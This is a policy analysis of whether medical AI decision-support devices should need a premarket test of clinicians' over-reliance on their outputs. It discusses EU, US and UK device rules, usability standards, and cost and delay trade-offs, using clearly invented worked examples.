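Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation sets safety requirements for every device. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group's summary of the part on usability, manufacturers must eliminate use-error risks or reduce them as far as possible, taking account of users' knowledge and whether training would help. This duty already applies, and it is stronger in one respect than Article 14 of the AI Act, whose wording on automation bias requires the company only to make people aware of a risk, not to reduce it.

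Whether this duty covers over-reliance depends on what counts as a use error. IEC 62366-1, the international usability standard, defines one as something a user does or fails to do that leads to a result the maker did not intend or the user did not expect. An endoscopist who stops searching carefully and misses a polyp fits that definition.

The standard says a device malfunction is not a use error, so a company might object that the software's miss was the cause. That objection is weak for a tool like GI Genius, because some misses are part of its normal performance and the maker designed it for endoscopists who keep searching.

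The company might also blame the user, since the standard excludes "abnormal use", a deliberate departure from normal use that the maker could not reasonably prevent through the interface. But a physician's approval of insulin doses without reading them would not qualify if a short question about other drugs would have made the physician stop and think, because the maker would have had a reasonable way to prevent it.

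The joint guidance treats human oversight as one way of controlling risk. The company should first make the design safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then give users safety information. A notice about automation bias is safety information, so it comes last. A company that could redesign the screen should not rely on a warning in the manual, although the warning may be the cheapest way to comply with the literal wording of Article 14.

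The guidance also gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical device, whose software should not let a person interrupt a critical part of the operation if that would put the patient at risk. The guidance does not discuss automation bias or explain what a company should do when the person supervising the software tends to agree with it.

The guidance says that the AI Act requires human oversight to be validated, in addition to the clinical evaluation that device law already requires. This is the closest European officials have come to telling companies they must test whether oversight works. The guidance lets companies choose the method, and it predates the 2026 amendments.

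### The standards that makers follow

Companies usually follow IEC 62366-1 to show that they have dealt with use error. The table below summarizes its process, with invented entries for GI Genius.

| Step in IEC 62366-1 | What the maker of GI Genius might do |
|---|---|
| Describe the users, patients and setting | Record that endoscopists vary in experience and often work to a full list |
| Identify safety-related features of the interface and possible use errors | Note that an endoscopist may search less when no square appears |
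| Identify hazards and hazardous situations | Record that a polyp may stay in the bowel |
| Describe the use scenarios in which harm could occur | Write out a case in which the software misses a flat polyp behind a fold |
| Choose scenarios for the final test | Include the missed polyp because a late cancer diagnosis is serious |
| Specify the interface and plan its evaluation | Decide what the screen shows when the software has flagged nothing |
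| Design the interface and test early versions | Watch a few endoscopists use a prototype, then change the display |
| Test the final design | Run simulated procedures with representative endoscopists, including some missed polyps |

The standard calls the early tests formative and the last one summative. The summative test corresponds to the human factors validation test in the FDA's guidance. If users make errors in the summative test, the company must investigate why and consider whether it can improve the interface.

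A company that followed every step this way would have tested for over-reliance before approval. But it could also follow every step and leave over-reliance off its list of use errors, just as it could leave it off the FDA's table of tasks. The standard does not set a number of participants or a pass rate, and it does not require the maker of an AI tool to include wrong outputs in its tests.

ISO 14971, the risk management standard, provides a better argument for including over-reliance tests. It requires the manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the manufacturer must add controls, verify that each one is effective, and judge the risk that remains. The manufacturer must also keep collecting information once the product is in use.

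Many decision-support tools rely on clinicians to catch dangerous recommendations. Under ISO 14971, a company that counts on this review to control risk should have evidence that it works. In a hypothetical example, 20 of every 1,000 insulin recommendations are dangerous in a way the physician could spot from the patient's record. If the company assumes in its risk file that physicians correct 18 of them, it expects two to reach patients. If physicians actually correct only six, 14 reach patients, and the risk is seven times the company's estimate. Any company that relies on physician review in its risk file is making an estimate of this kind, even if nobody has written it down.

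ISO/TS 24971-2 gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. An earlier British and American guide to the subject, BS/AAMI 34971, lists "overtrust" as a source of hazards, alongside data problems and model bias. Such guidance helps companies identify over-reliance as a hazard and makes it harder for them to claim they never considered it. But it adds no requirements to ISO 14971 and does not define how much over-reliance is acceptable.

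### A named bias without a test

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the AI Act names. Their main objection is that the Act does not specify how to establish that a developer has complied, which is difficult because the duty concerns awareness, a state of mind. They see a considerable risk that developers will treat the duty as a simple notice requirement, which they argue would be a mistake because Article 14 as a whole requires effective oversight. On their reading, the developer has to check whether its measures worked.

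That reading makes bias hard to prove, since a single decision rarely shows it. A physician who approved one wrong dose may have trusted the software too much or misread the patient's record. Re-enacting the process as an experiment after an accident would probably be too expensive, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect disputes to depend on expert witnesses, who might check time stamps for signs that people decided too quickly. They add that in some fields people cannot agree on the correct decision, as when an employer and a software company define fair hiring differently.

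These objections are less serious for a medical product that isn't yet approved. The developer can show many physicians the same set of right and wrong recommendations and count which ones they approve, without having to prove what any one physician was thinking. Medicine also often has a better standard of correctness than hiring does, such as a tissue sample or the agreement of several specialists. The greater difficulty is that Article 14 doesn't require a company to run such a test or specify how a notified body should judge the result.

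Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that developers may overcorrect. The Act mentions only the danger of trusting a system too much, so a developer could protect itself by making users doubt everything. At Hospital A in the earlier example, the clinician and the tool together found 89 patients. Suppose stern warnings led the clinician to catch three of the tool's misses instead of one, but to accept only 80 of its correct finds instead of 88. The team would then find 83 patients, missing six more than before even though over-reliance had fallen.

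The usual reply to the critics is that technical standards can supply the missing test. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised for a particular law, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Laux and Ruschemeier accept this approach and propose that the standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the expected measures change with the evidence.

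They suggest that the gold standard might be to test each oversight arrangement with real people, but doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose the cost on all high-risk systems. As a cheaper alternative, they propose a checklist of known causes and remedies, verified by psychologists. A checklist would at least make a developer consider time pressure or a misleading display, though it would not show how often physicians approve a wrong dose. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes deciding when overseers recognise automation bias as an open challenge, and compliance testing as likely to be complex.

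No harmonised standard on oversight was available when Laux and Ruschemeier published their article in July 2025. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had begun drafting one, prEN 18229-1, which covers human oversight, logging and transparency. A standard for every high-risk sector has to suit recruitment software as well as polyp detectors, so it is unlikely to specify a clinical simulation in much detail. National guides, including one from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, may help companies interpret Article 14, but following a guide does not create the same presumption of compliance as following a harmonised standard.

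### When the duties start, and whether devices will stay under them

The AI Act originally set August 2027 as the starting date for medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, moved it to 2 August 2028 for both the developer's duties under Article 14 and the hospital's under Article 26. Under the Act's transitional rules, a system already on the market by the starting date generally has to meet these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so some existing tools may not have to meet them for years.

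Legislators came close to removing medical devices from the Act's direct high-risk requirements. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. Products under Section A laws must meet the high-risk requirements directly. For products under Section B laws, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and the EU has to write any AI requirements into the product law itself. Medical Device Network reported that the European Parliament voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to move medical devices from Section A to Section B.

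In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry body MedTech Europe explains why it wanted a single route, with companies meeting the AI requirements through the device regulations they already follow. The campaign group Health Action International warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that this would leave devices with the high-risk label but without meaningful high-risk obligations. In May 2026, legislators agreed to move machinery to Section B and leave medical devices in Section A.

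The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit particular duties where device law gives equal or better protection, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. The duties it can limit include those in Article 14 but not those in Article 26.

The Commission will therefore have to decide whether the duty to reduce use error achieves the same thing as Article 14. Arguably it achieves more, because it requires companies to lower the risk. But device law does not name automation bias, so a company might overlook over-reliance under the general duty when it would have noticed it under Article 14. If the Commission limits Article 14 without telling companies to treat over-reliance as a use error, it will remove the only explicit mention of the problem in either law.

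A separate revision of device law could still exempt devices from the Act's direct requirements. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) concerns a bill that would amend the device regulations and move devices to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. A Commission official quoted by RAPS said the aims were to avoid duplication and keep the device framework primary.

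On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's public health committee backed removing duplicate requirements, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants the Commission to propose rules tailored to AI devices, and health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. This is a negotiating position, not law. According to a note from the Council of the EU (2026), the Parliament itself was due to vote in early 2027. Tailored rules could specify a test of reliance more precisely than Article 14 does, or leave the subject out.

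### Britain and the international principles

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, where approved bodies play much the same role as notified bodies in the EU. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees the system. Its AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox that began in 2024, is a supervised programme in which the agency and selected companies work through the problems a product raises. It would be a sensible place to develop tests of over-reliance, because companies could try a method before any rule required it.

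A national commission on AI in healthcare has since made 44 recommendations, and the government accepted them all in September 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that they call for regulation in proportion to risk throughout a product's life, with authorisation in stages, closer postmarket monitoring and more transparency. The MHRA is also expanding the Airlock. Staged authorisation could let a few hospitals use a tool while investigators check how often clinicians catch its errors, before the regulator allows wider sale. Testing before approval and monitoring after it would then be less distinct than they are in the United States.

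A health bill now before Parliament would let ministers create a licensing system for devices, including AI software. The MHRA could then assess products itself instead of leaving that to approved bodies. Later regulations would set the details, and any British requirement on over-reliance would fit best there.

The clearest international statement that standalone accuracy is not enough is in a set of principles for good machine learning practice. The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published the first version in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their rules, issued its own in January 2025. One principle is that developers of tools that work with a human should focus on how well the human and the AI perform together, not only on how the model performs alone.

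The principles do not bind companies unless a regulator adopts them. A developer could also follow this principle just by comparing a clinician using the tool with one working unaided. At Hospital A, that comparison would show a clear gain but would not measure the over-reliance.

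## The case for requiring an over-reliance assessment before approval

Under most of the US and European rules, a company can complete its usability work without finding out how often clinicians follow its tool when it is wrong. Supporters of a new requirement think the company should have to find out. Their reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision-support tool benefits patients to the extent that it improves team performance, which is how often the clinician using the tool reaches the right decision.
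2. Standalone accuracy does not determine team performance.
3. The developer controls the tool's interface and knows how the tool fails.
4. Hospitals and patients cannot check for themselves how clinicians respond to the tool's errors.
5. The developer should therefore supply evidence on over-reliance before selling the tool.

### Accuracy figures and clinical decisions

Decision-support software affects patients only through what clinicians do, so it makes sense to judge it by their decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (2026) argues for this reason that researchers should study how clinicians and algorithms interact, as well as the algorithms themselves. Safety reports offer some support. According to Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, most reports about AI devices concerned the data fed to the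 software, but human factors problems were proportionally more common in events that harmed patients. Human factors problems include over-reliance but also much else.

The main objection is that a tool can help patients without improving anyone's decisions. If a radiologist reads X-rays just as well with a tool but twice as fast, patients get their results sooner. But the radiologist may be saving some of that time by checking less. In that case the faster reading comes with over-reliance, and a regulator would still want to know how much.

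The best support for the claim about standalone accuracy comes from *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020). The paper uses an FDA example of a hospital monitor that warns staff when a patient is about to become unstable. The company retrains the algorithm, which keeps the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate but can now give the warning 15 minutes before the patient deteriorates. Because staff then wait longer to see any sign of trouble, they may start to doubt the alarms and ignore them. The new version could therefore perform better in standalone tests and still help patients less.

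Gerke and colleagues also point to older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. US public health insurance offered financial incentives to use it in the early 2000s, but a later study found that physicians did no better with it, and in some ways did worse.

Even the software's own accuracy can depend on the user. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 operators used an ultrasound AI on the same five patients. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. With only five patients, 40% means two correct answers, so the wide variation matters more than the exact figures.

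However, an accurate enough tool can help even a clinician who never questions it. The clinician in the earlier hospital example finds 80 of 100 patients unaided and accepts about 97% of the tool's correct finds. If that clinician caught none of the tool's misses, the two together would find 0.97*s* patients, where *s* is the number the tool finds. That is more than 80 whenever *s* is at least 83. A regulator could therefore require that a tool clearly outperform clinicians, instead of requiring a study of reliance.

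This would work for some products, but it requires a fair comparison with clinicians on the same cases. It also assumes that the tool is as accurate in each hospital as it was in testing. At Hospital B, where the tool found only 60 patients, a clinician who relied on it completely would have found about 58. A high accuracy figure also does not show how many of the remaining misses the clinician would catch with a better screen.

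### What the developer knows and what a buyer can find out

Developers decide what the clinician sees and when. In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) call the tool's place in the workflow an underappreciated part of bringing AI into practice. A tool for reading medical images might sort cases before the clinician looks at them, or interpret the images without a clinician. The tool's design often also determines whether a radiologist forms an opinion before or after seeing its answer.

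Developers also have examples of their tool's mistakes. A GI Genius file in Innolitics's database describes a standalone test on 150 colonoscopy videos. Of these, 105 contained a total of 338 polyps that doctors had removed and laboratories had examined. At a detection rate of 88%, the software would miss about 40 polyps in a set of that size. The company could show those clips to endoscopists and count how many of the missed polyps they find.

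Many healthcare providers want developers to carry this responsibility. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments on generative AI devices. According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), provider groups argued that developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools and should answer for their safety and performance. Providers have an interest in this position because they might otherwise bear some of the responsibility.

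The claim about developers' knowledge is weakest for generative AI. Many of these products use a general-purpose model from another company, and the developer may know little about its training data or architecture, as Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. The supplier may also update the model after the device goes on sale, according to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*. The developer could then have tested clinicians with a model that its customers no longer use. But a developer with enough examples of a model's mistakes can study how clinicians respond to them without understanding why the model makes them.

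Buyers are in a worse position. The earlier count of 1,357 authorised AI devices comes from an August 2026 study by Lunde and five co-authors in *PLOS Digital Health*. They combined the FDA's list with a catalogue from the American College of Radiology, and used software to extract trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summaries.

| Evidence the study found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
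|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed paper | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. The study describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its breakdown lists four as retrospective.

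These figures support the premise about buyers better than any claim about over-reliance. The study did not record whether trials examined how clinicians responded to wrong outputs. It also did not compare AI devices with devices without AI, so it cannot show that AI devices are unusually short of evidence. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) reports a much higher figure for a broader question: 505 of 903 devices, or 56%, had a clinical performance study when the FDA cleared them. Lunde and co-authors complain that clinicians, hospitals and patients cannot judge independently whether a device improves care.

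The American Medical Association's *AI tool evaluation guide* gives physicians and purchasers a method for assessing a tool's intended users, the relevance of its validation data, its risks and safeguards, and the plan for monitoring it. A large hospital can also test a tool on its own patients. But many answers to the guide's questions have to come from the seller, and a seller that has never studied over-reliance has no findings to share.

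A single hospital will also see few cases that could reveal over-reliance. At Hospital A, for every hundred patients with the disease, the tool missed six whom the clinician alone would have found. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, there would be six such cases in every 10,000 patients, and nothing in the records would identify them. A developer can gather these cases from many hospitals and put them into one test.

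### Why before sale

A developer can change a screen fairly cheaply while the product is still a prototype. After launch, a change may require a new submission and new training, and clinicians will have formed habits around the old screen. Patients will also have been exposed to any problem the company discovers late. These are good reasons to test early if an early test can detect over-reliance.

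Gerke and colleagues expect performance to vary more between testing and practice for AI tools than for drugs, because staffing, training and workflow all affect how people use software. They conclude that outcomes will be hard to predict, even with human factors tests, unless those tests take place in real clinical settings.

The four premises also leave a gap in the argument. They show that the developer is the natural party to test for over-reliance if anyone should, but not that the test is worth requiring. That depends on whether over-reliance harms enough patients to matter, and whether a test before sale can predict it well enough to change a product or a decision. A supporter who cannot establish both has a good case for asking developers to share what they know, but a weaker one for delaying a useful tool.

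### From judging products to judging systems

Gerke and colleagues want regulators to go further than testing a tool with its users. They argue that the FDA and its counterparts have mainly regulated products, whereas the effect of an AI tool depends on a system that includes the care team, the hospital and the insurer. For example, a regulator might approve a tool on the understanding that physicians can overrule it, but they may rarely do so if an insurer pays only for what the tool recommends. A simulation with volunteer physicians would not reproduce that pressure.

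In a full system approach, a regulator might approve a tool for one hospital at a time, after reviewing that hospital's staffing, training and workflow, and revisit the decision as conditions change. Gerke and colleagues point to a loose precedent in Britain, where the fertility regulator licenses individual clinics to carry out mitochondrial replacement, a technique that prevents a mother from passing on certain inherited diseases. A clinic also needs separate permission for each patient.

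They think this is not feasible for medical AI because regulators lack the expertise, money and political support. They also accept that it might hold back innovation. They suggest smaller steps that regulators could take instead, such as demanding a fuller analysis of how doctors and nurses react to a tool's outputs, requiring training, or asking for clinical trials in the settings where the company plans to sell the tool. Regulators could also have companies test versions that leave clinicians more or less discretion.

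Gerke and colleagues suggest that more autonomous tools may behave more predictably, because fewer human reactions come between the software and the patient. This is awkward for supporters of a requirement, since a developer facing a demanding user test might decide that the easiest way to pass is to build a tool that works without a user.

The most complete current proposal, *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* by Rebecca Mathias and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2026), stays closer to the paperwork companies already prepare. They reviewed usability and safety standards, regulatory guidance and research on AI in healthcare, and consulted experts in clinical practice, regulation and human factors. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) summarises their finding that existing approval requirements address many human factors risks only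 in part.

The table below applies their seven risks to an invented program that drafts chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check and sign. The FDA gave two real products of this kind, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, its Breakthrough Device designation in 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The designation is meant to speed up development and review, but it does not allow the company to sell the product.

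| Risk | How it might arise with the drafting program |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood output | The draft reads "no acute findings" and the radiologist takes this to mean a normal X-ray |
| Miscalibrated trust | The radiologist trusts drafts about rare diseases as much as drafts about common ones, or rewrites good drafts |
| Automation bias | The radiologist signs a draft that leaves out a visible lung nodule |
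| Deskilling | After years of editing drafts, the radiologist finds less when the program is down |
| Technostress | Correcting one draft after another wears the radiologist out |
| Indication creep | A hospital starts using a program designed for adults on children |
| Errors after system changes or between operating modes | An update stops the program reporting old fractures, and the radiologist assumes there are none |

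Only some of these are forms or causes of over-reliance, so the proposal is broader than a requirement to assess over-reliance before approval. Its seven recommendations also cover the whole use of a device. Manufacturers should define the users, the setting and the division of tasks between person and software. They should present results clearly, fit the tool into existing workflows, train users where necessary and provide a safe fallback if the system fails. After launch, they should watch for misuse and over-reliance, correct what they find, and tell users about changes to the system.

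Mathias and colleagues kept the recommendations general so that they would suit many devices and fit into existing documents. But an evaluator would therefore still have to decide how much over-reliance is too much. The team next plans to try the guide in pilot projects with actual devices.

### Five levels of requirement

A regulator that accepted the argument could do anything from asking for a document to making approval depend on data collected later. The table gives invented examples of what the maker of the X-ray program might submit at each level. Each level includes everything in the levels above it.

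| Level | What the company must do | What it might submit for the X-ray program |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Written risk analysis | Identify how clinicians could over-rely on the tool and what harm could follow | Entries for signing a draft that omits a collapsed lung and for signing one that describes a tumour that isn't there |
| 2. Documented countermeasures | Explain how the design reduces each risk | Screens that show the X-ray before the draft, and a list of conditions the program often misses |
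| 3. Test with users | Measure how clinicians respond to right and wrong outputs | Results from 20 radiologists who read 240 X-rays with and without drafts, 40 of which were wrong |
| 4. Pass mark | Meet limits set in advance | Proof that radiologists do better with drafts, and that wrong drafts spoil no more than a fifth of the readings they get right alone |
| 5. Approval conditional on later data | Collect agreed evidence after sale or risk losing approval | A plan for independent radiologists to re-read 2,000 signed reports from five hospitals within a year |

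A written analysis costs little and would prevent a company from overlooking the problem. The company could draw on published lists of causes. *MDEF-AI* (2026), a framework for evaluating decision support, lists the tendency to treat a missing alert or a low risk score as reassurance, and describes automation bias as strongest under time pressure and with tools that have been accurate in the past. But a company can list a risk and then call it unlikely without any evidence. Similarly, a countermeasure it documents, such as a screen design, may look sensible but not change what radiologists do.

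A test with users produces evidence if the rule specifies what to test. The US rule for polyp detectors does not. The usability results in the GI Genius file consist of average scores between 3.87 and 4.73, no usability errors and no changes to the colonoscopy workflow. They do not show how many polyps the endoscopists found that the tool had not marked. A more useful rule would require investigators to record the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* advises. Investigators could then count how often clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result, and how often they did the reverse.

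US law already sets a standard for how well clinicians must perform with some AI tools. eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* covers software that helps radiologists judge whether a lesion is suspicious for cancer, and it requires results showing that the device "improves reader performance". The companion rule for detection software, reproduced by AGORA, an archive of AI laws, also requires an improvement but accepts standalone tests or side-by-side comparisons as possible alternatives to a reader study. In a reader study, clinicians judge the same cases with and without the tool.

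The X-ray program could meet such a standard and still cause a lot of over-reliance. Suppose the average radiologist working alone reads 200 of the 240 X-rays correctly, including 30 of the 40 for which the program's draft is wrong. With the drafts, the radiologist reads 208 correctly, but only 18 of those 40.

| X-rays read correctly | Alone | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Draft is right (200 X-rays) | 170 | 190 |
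| Draft is wrong (40 X-rays) | 30 | 18 |
| **Total (240 X-rays)** | **200** | **208** |

The program improves reader performance, so it would pass on that measure. But if the radiologist would also read all 18 of those X-rays correctly alone, the wrong drafts caused errors on 12 of the 30 X-rays that the radiologist reads correctly alone. That is 40%, twice the hypothetical rule's 20% limit.

Refusing approval on that ground alone would probably be a mistake. The drafts corrected 20 readings and spoiled 12, and the balance would be better in ordinary use, because a test of this kind deliberately includes more wrong drafts than the program would normally produce. It makes more sense to require a redesign when a tool exceeds a limit on over-reliance. The company would have to test another version, perhaps one that hides the draft until the radiologist has noted a first impression, and show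 whether it prevents some of the 12 errors while keeping the 20 corrections. This would apply Gerke and colleagues' idea of testing versions that give clinicians different amounts of discretion.

Conditional approval is the most demanding level only if it adds to the requirements of the others. Lunde and co-authors propose adding requirements in stages for AI devices in general. A company would validate the software on past data before clearance. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 people in real clinical workflows, with safety and usability among the outcomes. Trials of at least 2,000 people would follow, measuring outcomes that matter to patients. If a regulator accepted a promise of later data in place of a user test, the company could start selling with less evidence on over-reliance than the test would have required.

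## The case against a new requirement

Opponents of a new requirement can accept that clinicians sometimes trust software too much and still make two independent arguments. The first is that existing usability and risk-management rules already oblige companies to deal with the problem, and that regulators should enforce those rules before writing more. The second is that requiring extra evidence before sale would delay useful tools, favour large companies and intrude on clinicians' judgement.

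### Running a wrong dose through the existing process

The best support for the existing process is *Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2024), a position paper by specialists from Siemens Healthcare, Philips Healthcare, Stryker, the Johner Institut and Benkana Interfaces. They analyse IEC 62366-1, the international usability standard, and identify features of AI that can affect safe use. They then explain, step by step, how to find, evaluate and reduce use-related risks within the existing process.

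Suppose a physician approves an insulin dose recommended by Advisor Pro even though the patient has just mentioned a new glucose-lowering drug. Usability engineers commonly divide the use of a device into perceiving, thinking and acting, and look for the stage where the error occurred. This physician read the dose correctly and pressed the intended button, but wrongly concluded that the dose suited this patient. Larger print or a better button would not help with that error.

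A more useful remedy would address the physician's mental model, or picture of how the software works. EMPIANA's *UUX für AI-fähige Medizinprodukte* (2026), a set of slides by a German usability consultancy, connects mental models to reasoning and decision-making, and notes that the FDA has recognised their importance in its draft guidance on AI devices. If the physician wrongly believes the software used the whole record, the company could show on the approval screen which data the software used.

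Under IEC 62366-1, a thorough company would also include this scenario in its final test, in which physicians would review a mix of safe and unsafe doses without knowing which were which. If a regulator then required a separate over-reliance assessment, the company would have to repeat the same test.

Industry groups have made this complaint about AI rules more generally. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association told the FDA that its draft AI guidance repeated existing guidance on human factors and several other subjects (Eglovitch, 2025, *Industry groups call for changes to FDA’s guidance*). AdvaMed, the largest association of device makers, said new rules for generative AI are unnecessary until someone has looked for gaps in the current ones (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*). In a letter, the Consumer Technology Association likewise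 urged the agency to check first whether existing oversight covers these products.

Regulators can also enforce the current process. *FDA Human Factors Final Guidance 2026* (Chen, 2026) warns that FDA inspectors can ask a company for its use-related risk analysis and its reasons for not submitting a test, even if the company left them out of its application. Inspectors can cite a company whose records don't support its decision.

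### Whether anyone has to count

The argument depends on companies treating acceptance of a wrong output as a use error, which IEC 62366-1 leaves optional. Even a company that does so doesn't have to report what share of wrong outputs its test users accept. It can fully comply with the standard without knowing whether physicians approve one unsafe dose in 20 or one in two.

Usability tests are also meant to expose design problems rather than measure how often they occur, and a handful of participants may be enough to expose one. If 15 physicians each review one unsafe dose and three approve it, the company has learned that the problem exists and can ask those three why they approved it. But the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 48%.

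In the United States, the FDA's 2022 draft guidance on human factors submissions called for a validation test of every new device with critical tasks, but the final version lets a company argue that it need not submit one. Chen lists compliance with IEC 62366-1 among the evidence that could support such an argument. For over-reliance, this is nearly circular, because a company could justify not submitting a study of wrong outputs by citing a process that never required one.

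Strigini and Gadala (2020), in *Human Factors Standards and the Hard Human Factor Problems*, suggest why ordinary usability work might miss over-reliance. They class automation bias with problems that arise from interactions between the user, the device and the place of use, such as the "cry-wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms train people to ignore real ones. An engineer who inspects only the screen could find nothing wrong, because the problem comes partly from the software's track record and partly from the user's workload.

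The argument from existing rules therefore supports a small amendment better than it supports leaving the rules alone. Regulators could state that accepting a wrong output counts as a use error, and require companies to include wrong outputs in final tests of decision-support tools and report how often users accept them. A company that already works as thoroughly as the one in the Advisor Pro example would have little to add.

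A proposed third part of IEC 62366 may be a suitable place for an over-reliance test. Described in BSI's *IEC 62A/1648/NP Medical devices*, it would explain how to apply the usability process to devices that use AI. But it would be a technical specification containing background and guidance, so a regulator that wanted every company to run the test would still have to require it.

### What a test might cost

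The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and healthcare systems, warned in its October comments on the FDA's generative AI paper that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and cede American leadership to competitors. The Chamber said the framework could be miscalibrated "in either direction", so it was not asking for as little regulation as possible.

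MDMA objected more bluntly, calling the 2022 draft guidance on human factors "too expansive" and complaining that the maker of a new surgical mask would have to submit a validation test, according to MedTech Dive. AdvaMed mostly asked for specific edits, including a year to adapt. The final guidance gave companies about two months, but it lets them justify not submitting a test, which answers much of MDMA's objection. A similar problem could still arise if a regulator demanded an over-reliance study for every product that contains AI.

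In a February letter to the US health department, AdvaMed (2026) reported that the FDA grants fewer than half of De Novo requests, while more than 80% of 510(k) submissions succeed each year. De Novo is the route for novel devices, and both GI Genius and Advisor Pro took it. AdvaMed blames unclear and inconsistent demands for evidence. The gap could also arise because novel products are harder to assess and have no predicate device for comparison, so the two rates don't show how much of the problem is regulatory. If AdvaMed is right, a vague duty to "address over-reliance" would make the problem worse, while a standard test with a published method might help.

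The warnings in the two letters can't be converted directly into a price for a reliance test, and there are few published figures on how much such tests cost or how long they take. Chen calls validation testing "costly" without giving an amount. The table below roughly estimates the cost of clinicians' time, assuming a company pays them $300 an hour.

| Work | Clinicians' time | Cost of that time |
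|---|---|---|
| Add unsafe doses to a simulation the company already plans | 15 physicians, 15 extra minutes each | About $1,100 |
| Run a new simulation | 15 physicians, two hours each | $9,000 |
| Run a new reader study | 20 radiologists, each reading 240 X-rays twice at two minutes a reading | $96,000 |

These figures are invented, and they leave out recruitment, preparing the cases, establishing the right answers and analysing the results, which together could easily cost more than the clinicians. A reader study also takes longer than the reading itself, because investigators usually leave several weeks between the two sessions so that radiologists forget the images.

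Still, the extra cost depends heavily on what testing the company already planned. A radiology tool maker that already runs a reader study has most of the data it needs, and can analyse separately the cases that the tool got wrong. A company with no planned user test would have to pay for all of it. Simulation at least avoids the expense of a trial on patients. MDMA itself defended simulated testing of surgical robots as best practice, arguing that testing in actual use "can be impractical and in some cases unsafe".

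A fixed cost burdens a small company more than a large one. If a full study cost $200,000, a large manufacturer with 400 hospital customers would spend $500 per hospital, and a start-up with ten customers would spend $20,000. The start-up might also lack the staff to design the study. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage by publishing a standard protocol or paying for shared sets of test cases, though a new kind of tool would probably still need its own.

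Some companies might avoid the requirement by building tools that the FDA doesn't regulate. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, described most generative AI tools as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said companies are concentrating on work such as administration until the agency explains what it wants. If an expensive test pushed more developers toward unregulated tools, clinicians could end up with more unexamined software and fewer approved tools. But Levy Friedman attributes the present caution to uncertainty, and a clear requirement could reduce that uncertainty.

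### How long a delay would be worth it

Delaying approval harms patients if the tool would have helped them in the meantime. At Hospital A in the earlier example, the tool raises the number of patients found from 80 to 89 in every 100 with the disease, even though over-reliance causes five to be missed. If the hospital sees 100 such patients a year, it finds nine more of them with the tool.

Suppose a test before approval leads to a better screen that recovers two of those five, and that a successor will replace the tool in five years either way. Without the test, the tool helps 9 patients a year for five years, or 45 in total. With the test, it helps 11 a year, but for less time. The totals are equal if the test delays the launch by about 11 months, so the test helps more patients only if the delay is shorter than that.

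In general, the break-even delay is *D* = *gT*/(*b* + *g*), where *b* is the number of patients the untested version would help each year, *g* is the average number of extra patients helped each year because of the test, and *T* is the time until the tool is replaced. We use an average for *g* because some tests will change nothing. If only one tool in four gains the better screen, *g* falls from 2 to 0.5 and the break-even delay falls to about three months.

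This makes the delay argument strongest for the most useful tools. If a tool helped only one patient a year instead of nine, the same average gain of 0.5 would justify waiting 20 months. If clinicians did worse with the tool than without it, as at Hospital B, a delay would spare patients harm.

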